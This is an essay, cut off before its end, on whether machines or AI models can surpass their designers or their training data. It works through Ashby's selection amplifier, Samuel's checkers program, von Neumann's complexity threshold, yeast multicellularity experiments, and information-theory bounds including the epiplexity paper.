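In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Her claim is about where the engine's procedures come from, not how well they work. For example, someone who orders a machine to try every combination of a lock has supplied the whole procedure, but the machine can still carry it out faster than they can.

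Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by doubting that anyone can be certain their own original work is more than a product of what they were taught. He also considered a weaker form of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", he wrote, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought people who deny that machines can surprise us assume that a mind, once it has a fact, immediately sees everything that follows from it.

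The word "supplies" is also ambiguous. Someone who writes down a set of axioms supplies every theorem that follows from them, in the sense that a proof needs nothing else, but may not know any interesting ones. A machine that works out the consequences can therefore produce theorems its designer didn't know, even if all of them were implicit in what the designer put in.

### Chollet's appeal to experience

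François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, defended a modern version of the principle from experience. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he observed that no human, nor any other intelligent thing we know of, has designed anything smarter than itself. Because billions of people have lived and died without doing so, he concluded that a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than its own.

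Few of those billions made a real attempt, since most died before there were computers and hardly any of the rest tried. In 1900 somebody could have made the same argument about powered aircraft. The claim is also weaker than it looks because it covers only single brains, and no single brain has designed a modern computer chip either. Chollet allows that civilisation as a whole may eventually build a superhuman AI, so his claim is about who can design one and doesn't limit how intelligent it can be.

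MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, cites AlphaGo Zero, which reached a far superhuman level at Go in three days without learning from human games. It also points out that human civilisation had no outside teacher: "we didn't learn from aliens". This counts against the view that knowledge can only be passed down, since the earliest humans had no calculus or metallurgy and their descendants have both.

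So the additional knowledge came from somewhere. In *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, published in The Technium, Kevin Kelly sees only two ways for something to create a thing greater than itself. Either the extra ability comes from nothing, or it comes from some greater intelligence behind the universe. He finds neither very satisfactory. Decades earlier, a psychiatrist had worked out a third possibility in some detail.

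### Ashby's selection amplifier

W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Roger Conant's 1981 collection of Ashby's writings includes his two papers on the question in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. The earlier one, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" (1952), asks whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. According to the chapter's introduction, the traditional argument from design for God's existence rests on the premise, considered self-evident, that it can't. Ashby concluded that it can, provided it can use information from its own experience. The machine's true designer is then both the person who built it and the environment it learns from.

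The later paper, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), explains how this could work. Ashby treats solving a problem as selecting an answer from a set of possibilities, and he thinks producing the possibilities is the easy part. For example, the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits can specify one. Ashby calculated that if we record the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air as binary digits, this equation appears over 100,000 times a second. A doodling child might write it too, but would be just as likely to write that the sum equals 2. A child with mathematical training produces fewer equations, because they have learned to reject the wrong ones.

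Ashby then considers the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer. He answers that a designer can select the thing that will do the selecting. A gardener can choose a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil without the gardener picking out any of them. Directors who appoint a personnel manager choose one person, who may then choose hundreds.

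We can make the comparison exact by measuring selection in bits. Choosing one of N equally likely options is a selection of log₂ N bits. In Ashby's example, he needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. His secretary then looks up Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. Ashby's 1-bit choice has therefore led to a 15.6-bit selection.

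A selection can be large without being difficult. Looking up a name takes little intelligence, so the secretary's success doesn't suggest that she is cleverer than Ashby. The other 14.6 bits also came from an ordinary source, the directory that the telephone company had compiled. Without it, she could still have found Green by dialing numbers at random and asking who was speaking, and the information would have come from the people who answered.

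### Why the amplifier breaks no conservation law

Ashby uses a comparison with steam power to answer the suspicion that all this gets something for nothing. He imagines medieval engineers who know levers and pulleys and say that no machine can do more work than its operator puts in. Yet one stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running. He uses a little energy to lift the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal releases much more, which drives the wheels. Energy is conserved throughout. The engineers' rule was correct for levers and pulleys, where the operator's muscles are the only source of energy, but a steam engine also gets energy from coal.

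The designer of a thinking machine is in the stoker's position. Ashby can accept that an effect contains no more than its causes supply, but he rejects the premise that the designer is the only cause. Without that premise, the conclusion doesn't follow. He thought the gain might be large. A workman who commands a thousand horsepower supplies only about a tenth of a horsepower from his own muscles, and an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. That figure is rhetorical, since IQ ranks people against each other and has no meaning at a million, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

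The analogy leaves open what corresponds to the coal. Ashby's machine gets its possibilities from a random source, such as the noise in a vacuum tube. He presented his ideas in March 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings on cybernetics in New York, and met the objection that randomness adds no information. A stream of random chess moves doesn't indicate which moves are good, so a machine that relied on it should play no better than before.

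Ashby replied that feedback from the results supplies the information. Suppose a chess program has two rules for the opening and tosses a coin to pick one. The toss doesn't improve its play on average. But if the program plays a thousand games with each rule and keeps the one that wins more, it learns something about chess that its designer may not have known. The objection is correct about noise on its own, but Ashby's scheme uses noise only to generate candidates, then selects between them based on the results of the games.

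Ashby had already built a small machine of this kind, the homeostat, which had four interconnected units, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to stay in the centre, the machine kept switching to another of about 300,000 circuit settings until they did. Ashby had taken these settings from a table of random numbers without working out which would succeed. But he had decided that success meant centred needles, and the machine could not improve on that decision.

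The designer's limits can therefore still affect the result through the choice of test. Ashby's more ambitious example is a machine that looks for a way of organising society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Writing down those conditions is much easier than finding a society that meets them, which is why the machine would be useful. But a police state might satisfy all three. A weak chess player can apply the rules that decide who has won as well as a champion can, but in economics someone has to choose what to measure. If that person chooses badly, a machine that excels at meeting the chosen measures is not obviously wiser than they are.

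Ashby took most seriously the objection that the search would take too long. A problem with a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible settings, has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no machine could test them all. If each part can be tested separately, 100,000 tests are enough, which would take a little over a day at one test a second. Most problems lie somewhere between these extremes. In the best case, every test rules out half of the remaining candidates, and 16 yes-or-no results are enough to find one telephone number in 50,000. Ashby hoped that social and economic problems would break up into nearly independent parts. That seems optimistic, given how quickly a change in wages affects prices and employment. His argument shows only that a designer's ability is no barrier in principle.

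### The checkers program and the quarrel over it

Around the same time, Arthur Samuel at IBM was building a program that could test the principle. He had started planning it at the University of Illinois before moving to IBM in 1949, and by 1952, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, it could play checkers against a person. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described versions that learned. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up features such as the advantage in pieces, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel gave it the rules, the general aim of getting ahead in pieces, and a list of features he thought might matter. He did not supply the right weights, or even specify whether a given feature was good or bad.

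In one of Samuel's learning methods, two copies of the program played each other. One adjusted its weights during the game by comparing its immediate estimate of a position with the estimate it reached by looking further ahead. The other kept its weights fixed. If the adjusting copy won, the other copied its weights and they started again. After eight or ten hours of play, the program was better at checkers than Samuel.

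This evidence is unusually clear because one man wrote the program and could say exactly what he had put into it, while the weights came from the games. It shows only that the program had overtaken one person at one game. The leading players could still beat it easily, so it did not meet even the best-expert reading for checkers. But the old argument is supposed to hold for every designer and every machine, so one counterexample is enough to refute it.

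Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He rejected the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone into it. He cited checkers programs that beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and showed originality in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy. He worried that people might lose control of such machines. Even if people could in principle understand everything a machine did, that might take them years, and the machine would have finished acting by then. He didn't think machines had overtaken the brain in general, and he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time.

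Samuel published a rebuttal to this account of his work in the same journal that September. In the passages in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine has no will and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. In his view, anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or hold that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

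Only a year earlier, Samuel had reported that his program played better than he did, and his rebuttal did not retract this. The rebuttal concerned purposes, while Wiener's examples concerned performance and control. A program can pursue exactly the goal its maker gave it and still pursue it better than the maker could. Samuel's slogan is compatible with a machine that surpasses its maker if the results of the program's practice games count among the things "put in". Otherwise, the program's weights are a counterexample to the slogan.

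Samuel had not changed his mind about Wiener two decades later. Commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. But he also wrote that Wiener had expected too little of computers. In 1952 Wiener had thought them too limited in size and organisation to rival the brain. Samuel replied that new chips had greatly narrowed the gap and that computers would take over many tasks Wiener had reserved for people. By then they disagreed much more about whether capable machines were dangerous than about whether they were possible.

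Wiener suspected that resistance to his view was partly religious. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he complains of layers of prejudice that forbid people to discuss God and man in the same breath and make them defend human dignity, as Descartes did, by putting man in a separate category. This may explain why the old principle has been popular, but it has no bearing on whether the principle is true.

### Von Neumann's threshold

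The mathematician John von Neumann thought the principle held for some machines and failed for others. In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he first explains why it is so plausible. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, as well as the apparatus to read that description and carry it out. It should therefore be the more complicated of the two, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Machine tools fit this pattern, since a lathe is more complicated than the bolts it turns. But living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated.

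To find out which intuition was right, von Neumann described a machine that copies itself, made of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, with a large supply of them around it. One component builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and another copies the instructions. A controller has the first build a new machine and the second copy the instructions, then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe all three components, the machine makes a duplicate of itself, instructions included. If they also describe another device, it builds that too.

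Given longer instructions, the same builder in this scheme can make something larger and more complicated than itself. Von Neumann saw no mystery in that, because the instructions supply the added complexity. They have the same role as the coal in the steam engine and the practice games in Samuel's program. The scheme doesn't include a source of better instructions. Von Neumann noted that a random change to the instructions would usually be fatal, but that a change to the part describing the further device would leave the machine able to reproduce, and its copies would inherit the changed by-product. In living things, natural selection then determines which changes last.

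In lectures at the University of Illinois the following year, von Neumann proposed that machines below a critical size can only build machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. Above that size, the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate and no proper definition of complexity. He used the word to mean something close to the ability to do difficult things, rather than how intricate an object looks. On this account, the old principle seems obvious because the tools people know best are far below the threshold.

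*Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, points out that von Neumann regarded self-replication as trivial, since a growing crystal achieves it, and therefore reads his complexity threshold as the minimum for evolution by natural selection. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, adds that he saw reproduction and evolution as ways to obtain complex machines that could solve real problems.

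In his 1950 paper, Turing compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering a pile of uranium. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. He thought most human minds were like the small pile, producing on average less than one idea for each one they received, while a few were like the large pile. He asked whether someone could build a machine that was like the large pile too.

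Neither man showed that human designers are above the threshold for building minds. The Technium argues that a frog could not invent a superior mind, that a chimpanzee probably couldn't either, and that people assume they can mainly because they can imagine one. When Kelly wrote that, his only encouraging example was Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics that the whole research community had failed to solve, so in some fields people have clearly built something that goes beyond what they had managed themselves. Kelly's other doubt is harder to answer. Even if humanity can create a mind somewhat greater than its own, that mind may not be able to create a still greater one, and the chain may not include every possible mind.

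## The analogy with single-celled organisms

Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* points out that for most of the Earth's history, life consisted mainly of single-celled organisms. Some of their descendants, humans, can prove theorems. Comparing people with cells can support an argument about descent (where people came from), composition (what they are made of), or distance (how far their abilities exceed a cell's). These arguments have different conclusions, and only the one about descent bears directly on the derivation claim.

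### The argument from descent

1. People descend from single-celled organisms.
2. People can do intellectual work that no single-celled organism can do.
3. Therefore, something can exceed what it derives from.

The astronomer Martin Rees comes close to this argument in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), where he writes that the further development of silicon computers could be "as dramatic as the evolution from monocellular organisms to humans". But he uses evolution to convey how large the change could be, not to argue against a limit, so the three steps above are not his position.

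The reasoning behind the analogy is sound. People descend from single-celled organisms and exceed them, and one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that nothing can exceed what it derives from. A defender of that principle could reply, following Descartes, that the cells were not the whole cause, since the environment determined which variants survived. As with Ashby's machine, this reply keeps the principle intact, but the principle then sets no limit on how far something can exceed what it derives from.

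Every person also starts out as one cell, which gives a quicker version of the argument. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, describe how a fertilised egg replicates and assembles itself into a thinking being. This example is weaker because billions of years of selection had already shaped the egg's genome, so most of the search was over before the egg existed.

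The argument does not establish how likely such an outcome is. Multicellular life has evolved at least 25 times, according to the biologist William Ratcliff in a New York Times interview (Zimmer 2012). Only five of those lineages became complex: animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae. Only animals have brains, and only one living species does mathematics. That single success is poor evidence about the odds, because anyone who asks about them must belong to a lineage where it happened, even if it happened on only one planet in a billion.

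### How evolution differs from training a model

The billions of years that evolution took are weak evidence of how long other processes should take. Natural selection changes genes only slightly in each generation, and most of what an animal learns dies with it. Learning within a lifetime is far faster. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion adjustments per generation. Human culture passes on some of what people learn. Training a model is more like learning within a lifetime than like natural selection, so neither the slow evolution of brains nor the sudden rise of human technology is a good guide to the pace of AI.

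Evolution also had no designer. If anything, this strengthens the argument from descent, because a process without foresight produced minds, while engineers can study their failures and try something else. Most of the published dispute over this difference is about AI's motives rather than its abilities. According to *The Selfish Machine*, Zador and LeCun argued in 2019 that AI would have no drive to dominate because natural selection didn't produce it. Their argument is meant to hold even if AI surpasses people in every respect, so it doesn't support a limit on AI's ability.

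The difference that does matter is that pretraining rewards a language model for imitating people, while nothing rewarded early animals for imitating cells. Animals inherited genes from single-celled ancestors, which is a kind of copying, but selection then favored those that survived and reproduced, whether or not they resembled their ancestors. An animal that behaved like none of its ancestors could leave more offspring than the rest. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that present-day AIs also learn by solving artificial problems. That part of their training is closer to evolution.

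A defender of the derivation claim can therefore still argue, more narrowly, that a system trained only to imitate people cannot exceed them. Human evolution is not a counterexample to this claim.

### Yeast that evolved into clusters

Biologists call it a "major transition" when separate organisms become parts of a larger one that reproduces as a unit. The standard example is the change from single cells to bodies. It happened too long ago for anyone to study the intermediate forms, but *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues, 2012) showed that its early stages can happen quickly.

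The researchers started with ten populations of genetically identical baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes and transferred only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh medium. After a week they replaced the wait with a ten-second spin in a centrifuge. Clumps were more likely to survive because they sink faster than single cells. After 60 transfers, branching, snowflake-like clusters dominated all ten populations. The clusters were 34 per cent fitter than single cells under these conditions. Without the settling step they seemed about 10 per cent less fit, though that result fell just short of statistical significance.

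A snowflake forms when new cells fail to separate from their mothers. One mutation is enough to cause this, and it can take over a population in as little as seven days, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* (Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2015). Selection then began to change the clusters as wholes. In the 2012 experiment, more of the cells in large clusters came to undergo programmed cell death. The dead cells seem to act as weak links where small branches can break off and start new clusters. After 14 transfers the offspring were about 40 per cent of their parent's size, and after 60 they were less than 20 per cent. A cluster that produces smaller offspring can produce more of them, so the cells that died helped the rest to reproduce.

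A longer experiment began in 2018 with 15 populations that already had the snowflake mutation. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. In the five populations that could not use oxygen, the average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000, and the largest were over a millimetre across. The ten populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because oxygen was scarce and didn't reach the inner cells of a large cluster. *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) followed ten of the populations to 1,000 days. In all ten, yeast with a doubled genome was dominant by day 50 and stayed dominant, because the doubling makes cells larger and longer, which makes clusters larger.

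The common ancestor of today's yeasts, which lived over 300 million years ago, was probably multicellular, according to *Genetic and environmental determinants of multicellular-like phenotypes in fission yeast*. The snowflakes may therefore have recovered an old ability instead of evolving a new one. Ratcliff, Herron and colleagues (2013) partly answered this objection in *Experimental evolution of an alternating uni- and multicellular life cycle* by getting similar results with *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga with no multicellular ancestors.

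The more serious limit for the question of intelligence is that the experimenters selected for sinking. The yeast evolved to sink, but no cluster developed anything like a nerve. The results make it less likely that life stayed single-celled for so long because forming groups at all was difficult, but the experiments did not test how a cluster of cells could evolve a brain.

### The argument from composition

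1. A person consists of cells, about 37 trillion of them according to Scientific American's *Stupid Humans*.
2. A person can do things that no cell can do.
3. Therefore, a whole can exceed every one of its parts.
4. Humanity may stand to a person as a body stands to a cell.
5. Therefore, humanity may exceed a person as far as a person exceeds a cell.

The yeast illustrates the first three steps well because Bozdag and colleagues measured both single cells and whole clusters. The clusters evolved from weaker than gelatin to about as tough as wood, an increase of over 10,000 times. Yet the stiffness of a single cell hardly changed (0.018 newtons per metre before, 0.019 after). The toughness came from branches of longer cells becoming entangled, which nobody could have found by testing cells one at a time.

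Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, applies the same idea to intelligence. He and Fields hold that all intelligent agents are collective intelligences, whose abilities depend on their parts and on how those parts are connected. McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, use the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. By that standard, groups of cells can be intelligent without a brain. Tadpoles whose facial organs are in the wrong places still grow into normal frogs, because the organs move along unusual routes until the face is right. If someone cuts a flatworm in two, the cells on one side of the cut build a head and those on the other side build a tail, although they were neighbours before the cut. Their position alone can't determine which they build, so they must be getting information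 from the rest of the fragment.

Groups of cells can also keep patterns of gene activity that single cells lose. When researchers move a single neural crest cell (one of the cells that migrate through the embryo and help form the face) to a new region, it adopts the gene activity of its new neighbours, but a group of these cells moved together keeps its original activity.

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, try to put a number on this kind of ability. They compare the cost of reaching a goal by random wandering with the cost to the organism:

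K = log₁₀(cost of a random walk / cost to the organism)

A score of K = 2 means that the organism is 100 times more efficient than chance. In the two cases studied, an amoeba following a chemical trail and a flatworm regrowing its head in a barium solution, the advantage ranged from about 200 times (K ≈ 2.3) to 10²¹ times (K = 21). These figures are hard to interpret as intelligence, because a stream also reaches the sea far sooner than a random walk would. The score also rises with the number of places where a random walk could go off course, even if the organism does nothing cleverer.

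According to the same paper, other critics object to the vocabulary. Adams argues that words such as "memory" and "decision" are only metaphors here, because real cognition needs representations that can be mistaken. Loy and colleagues find that experiments on learning in single-celled organisms often have clear limits or fail to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms store an electrical pattern that sets how many heads to grow after an injury. Experimenters can rewrite this pattern, and the number it sets may differ from the number of heads the worm has now. McMillen and Levin do not claim that any of this reaches the level of human thought.

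The composition argument doesn't depend on whether we call what cells do cognition. If cells have no cognition, the whole exceeds its parts by even more. In *The Secrets Of Intelligence Lie Within A Single Cell*, the biologist Brian Ford suspects that most of the brain's power comes from processing inside each neuron and not from the connections between them. He calls this a hunch, but if it is true, organising many simple parts achieves less than the argument suggests.

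### Whether humanity resembles a body

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and most give up their own reproduction; as Zimmer notes, only eggs and sperm have a chance of outliving us. Each cluster of snowflake yeast also grows from one cell, so it contains few rivals. But people have different genes and different interests, and humanity as a whole has never reproduced or competed with other humanities. Any coordination it has must come from other sources, such as language, law and trade.

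Even simple groups attract members that take more than they give. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, Driscoll and Travisano (2017) repeated the settling experiment with a different yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*. Clusters evolved in all ten populations by the tenth round, but single-celled free-riders persisted among them. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) examines one such strain, which attaches itself to the clusters and sinks with them while growing faster than they do.

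The comparison with a body exaggerates how well integrated humanity is. It gives some reason to expect a great deal from large, well-organised collectives, but these include human ones, so anyone who uses it to argue that an AI could surpass humanity also gives a reason to think humanity is hard to surpass. Copies of one AI model might resemble the cells of a body more closely than people do, since they start out identical, but the analogy can't establish that they would cooperate as cells do.

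### The argument from distance

1. A cell cannot grasp what a person can do.
2. An AI could be as far beyond people as people are beyond a cell.
3. Therefore, people may be unable to picture what such an AI could do.

Writers often use animals instead of cells in this analogy. Rees suggests that machines in the far future may have insights as far beyond our imagination as string theory is beyond a mouse's. In Edge's *Deep Time And The Far Future*, he expects changes greater than those that led from single-celled organisms to humans, and at a much faster rate. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines ants that somehow aligned humans with ant interests, and asks how they could have done it. He says he needs an analogy because a human author can't give an example of an option that no human could have thought of.

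That is a fair reason for using the analogy as an illustration. But the second premise assumes the gap that a sceptic doubts, and no fact about mice or ants makes that gap more probable. Rees also has a reason for expecting a gap that doesn't depend on the analogy, which is that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of brains but not of computers.

The premise also assumes that cells, mice, people and AIs can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Kelly and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) both reject this. If they are right, an AI could be far beyond us in some respects and easy to understand in others.

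A forum post, *why do people think humans are stupid*, argues that the step from ants to people may be different in kind from any step beyond people. People invented the idea of a universal computer and can learn how one works, which no ant can. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out any procedure that a computer can. The post also argues that more computing power may help less than it seems, because the computation a search needs grows exponentially with its depth. If each step of a plan offers ten options and there is no way to rule any out in advance, a machine a million times faster than a person can look only six steps further ahead.

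This makes an absolute barrier to understanding less plausible, but a practical one is still quite possible. Working through a billion steps by hand would take much longer than a lifetime, and even someone who followed every step might have no idea why the answer was right.

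## The argument that processing cannot add information

The strongest formal version of the derivation claim comes from information theory. Training a model is a computation on the human record, and two theorems limit what any computation can get out of its input. Both theorems are correct, so anyone who rejects the claim must show either that the theorems limit the wrong quantity or that the system has input besides the human record.

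### The data-processing inequality

Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack. A witness sees only its colour and tells a clerk, who writes a report. Let X be the suit of the card, Y the witness's statement and Z the clerk's report. The clerk knows nothing about the card except what the witness said, which we write as X → Y → Z. The data-processing inequality holds for every chain of this kind:

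I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. This uncertainty is called entropy, H(X) = Σ P(x) · log₂(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum runs over all possible values. Four equally likely suits have an entropy of 2 bits. After the witness says "red", the two remaining suits have an entropy of 1 bit, so the statement carries 1 bit of information about the suit, and the clerk's report can't carry more. If the clerk writes "hearts" for every red card and "spades" for every black one, the report will name the right suit half the time, but its readers still learn only the colour.

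To get the derivation claim, let X be the state of the world, Y the human record and Z a model trained on that record. If the record is the model's only access to the world, the model can't contain more information about the world than the record does. Random choices during training don't add any, because they are unrelated to the world.

Even so, the inequality limits the model by what the record contains, not by what any person knows. Nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of the record, so this limit is far above what even the best contributor knows. It may also be above what all the contributors have understood. Galileo's notebooks from 1612 and 1613 show Neptune, which he took for a star. Astronomers noticed this only in 1980, although the notebooks and Neptune's orbit had both been available for over a century.

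### Kolmogorov complexity

The inequality applies to things that could have turned out differently, each with some probability. A proof or a chess position is a fixed object, and Claude Shannon's theory, from which the inequality comes, assigns no information to something that is certain. Kolmogorov complexity fills this gap. It is the same K that sets the weights in the Legg–Hutter score:

K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

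In this formula, x is a string of binary digits, U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program and |p| is the program's length in bits. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are too few short programs. Choosing a different computer changes K by at most a fixed amount.

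The counterpart of the data-processing inequality is

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where f is a procedure that a computer can carry out, K(f) is the length of the shortest program for it, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on x. The reason is simple. To print f(x), one can run the shortest program for x and pass the result to the program for f, and c covers the code that joins them. For example, a random 1,000-digit number takes about 3,300 bits to write down. Its square has about 2,000 digits and looks as though it needs twice as many bits, but "square this number" is a short instruction, so the complexity hardly rises.

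If x is the human record and f is the training procedure, then f(x) is the trained model. Apart from any random numbers used in training, the model can be only slightly more complex than the record.

### Why a proof can be hard to find and contain almost no new information

The clerk could never have worked out by thought alone whether a red card was a heart or a diamond. When the inputs fit two answers equally well, more computation can't determine which is right.

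Mathematics is different, because the axioms already settle the answer. The usual axioms of set theory fit on a page, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from them. A short program could find a proof by generating every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and running a proof checker on each until one passes. The complexity of that proof is therefore at most the complexity of the theorem's one-line statement plus a constant, however long the proof is. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, but by this measure the proof adds almost no information to the statement.

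The bound is correct, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so it leaves out the work that makes mathematics difficult. The search program is short, but it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe.

Mutual information also doesn't measure the work needed to derive one thing from another, so a person can have all the information about something, in Shannon's sense, and still not know it. For example, if someone multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, the product determines the primes, so it carries complete information about them. Yet much of online security relies on nobody being able to work them out.

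### Information for a learner with limited computing power

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to both classical theories' assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power. The paper identifies three results that follow from this assumption and conflict with practice.

The first result, given above, is that a deterministic process can't add information. Yet mathematicians gain knowledge by reasoning from axioms, and AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess from the rules alone. The second is that the total information in two things doesn't depend on which one you learn first. But in practice, language models predict English text better from left to right than from right to left. The third is that a model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced the data. The researchers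 say one could reasonably conclude from this that models pretrained on human data can't surpass human intelligence. This conclusion is the derivation claim, and they think the argument for it fails.

Their alternative is to ask how briefly someone could describe a dataset X using only programs that run within a time limit T. Each program P gives a probability to every possible dataset, and the cost of describing X with it is

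|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits still needed to pick out the actual data once one has the program (E stands for an average over the datasets that could have occurred). If P* is the program with the lowest total, then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

The epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), short for "epistemic complexity", measures the structure that a learner with time limit T can extract. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), measures what still looks random to that learner. For a million coin tosses, the best program gives every outcome equal probability. That program is tiny, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is a million bits. For a million alternating digits, both are close to zero. English text has more epiplexity than either, because a long program that captures grammar and facts saves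 more bits in encoding the text than the program itself takes up.

With these definitions, a deterministic computation can add information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. If the seed has 256 bits and the sequence a million, the sequence's Shannon entropy is only 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole sequence. Yet Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is nearly as many bits as the sequence has, for an observer who lacks the seed and whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. But the added information is of no use to anyone trying to learn, since the epiplexity stays close to zero.

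### Experiments with rows of cells

The researchers used elementary cellular automata to test whether computation can also add structure worth learning. Each automaton is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. At each step, a rule updates all the cells at once, using only each cell's value and those of its two neighbours. For three of the 256 possible rules, the researchers applied the rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

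| Rule | New value of each cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | As high as possible | None |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the pattern moves one place to the right and flips at each step, so after 48 steps it is the original row in a new position. The models learned this quickly and then had nothing left to learn. They made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computing power, because that rule produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in partly predictable ways. The three rules are about equally short and take similarly little computation to run, so Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes them, but a learner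 can get a great deal from rule 54 and almost nothing from the other two.

A further experiment with rule 54 compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that worked through the rows in between. With limited computing power, the direct models did better, and they seem to have learned more and more about the travelling patterns. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the rule itself. So the models without enough computing power to run the short rule needed a longer program than the one that had generated the data.

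Epiplexity therefore depends on the learner as well as the data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, makes a similar point about simulated price histories. A risk model can learn from them, but their epiplexity can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code. Finzi and colleagues expect such collapses to be rare with natural data. In principle, a simulation from the basic laws of physics could replace a description of the world, but it would probably require more computing power than any learner could have.

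### Learning a skill that the source did not use

The third paradox matters most for the derivation claim, because it concerns whether a model can learn an ability that its source never used. The paper uses an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. If a model reads a murder mystery and can predict the name revealed at the end, it must have worked out who did it. The author may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, without ever solving the case, so predicting a text can take a skill that its author did not use to write it.

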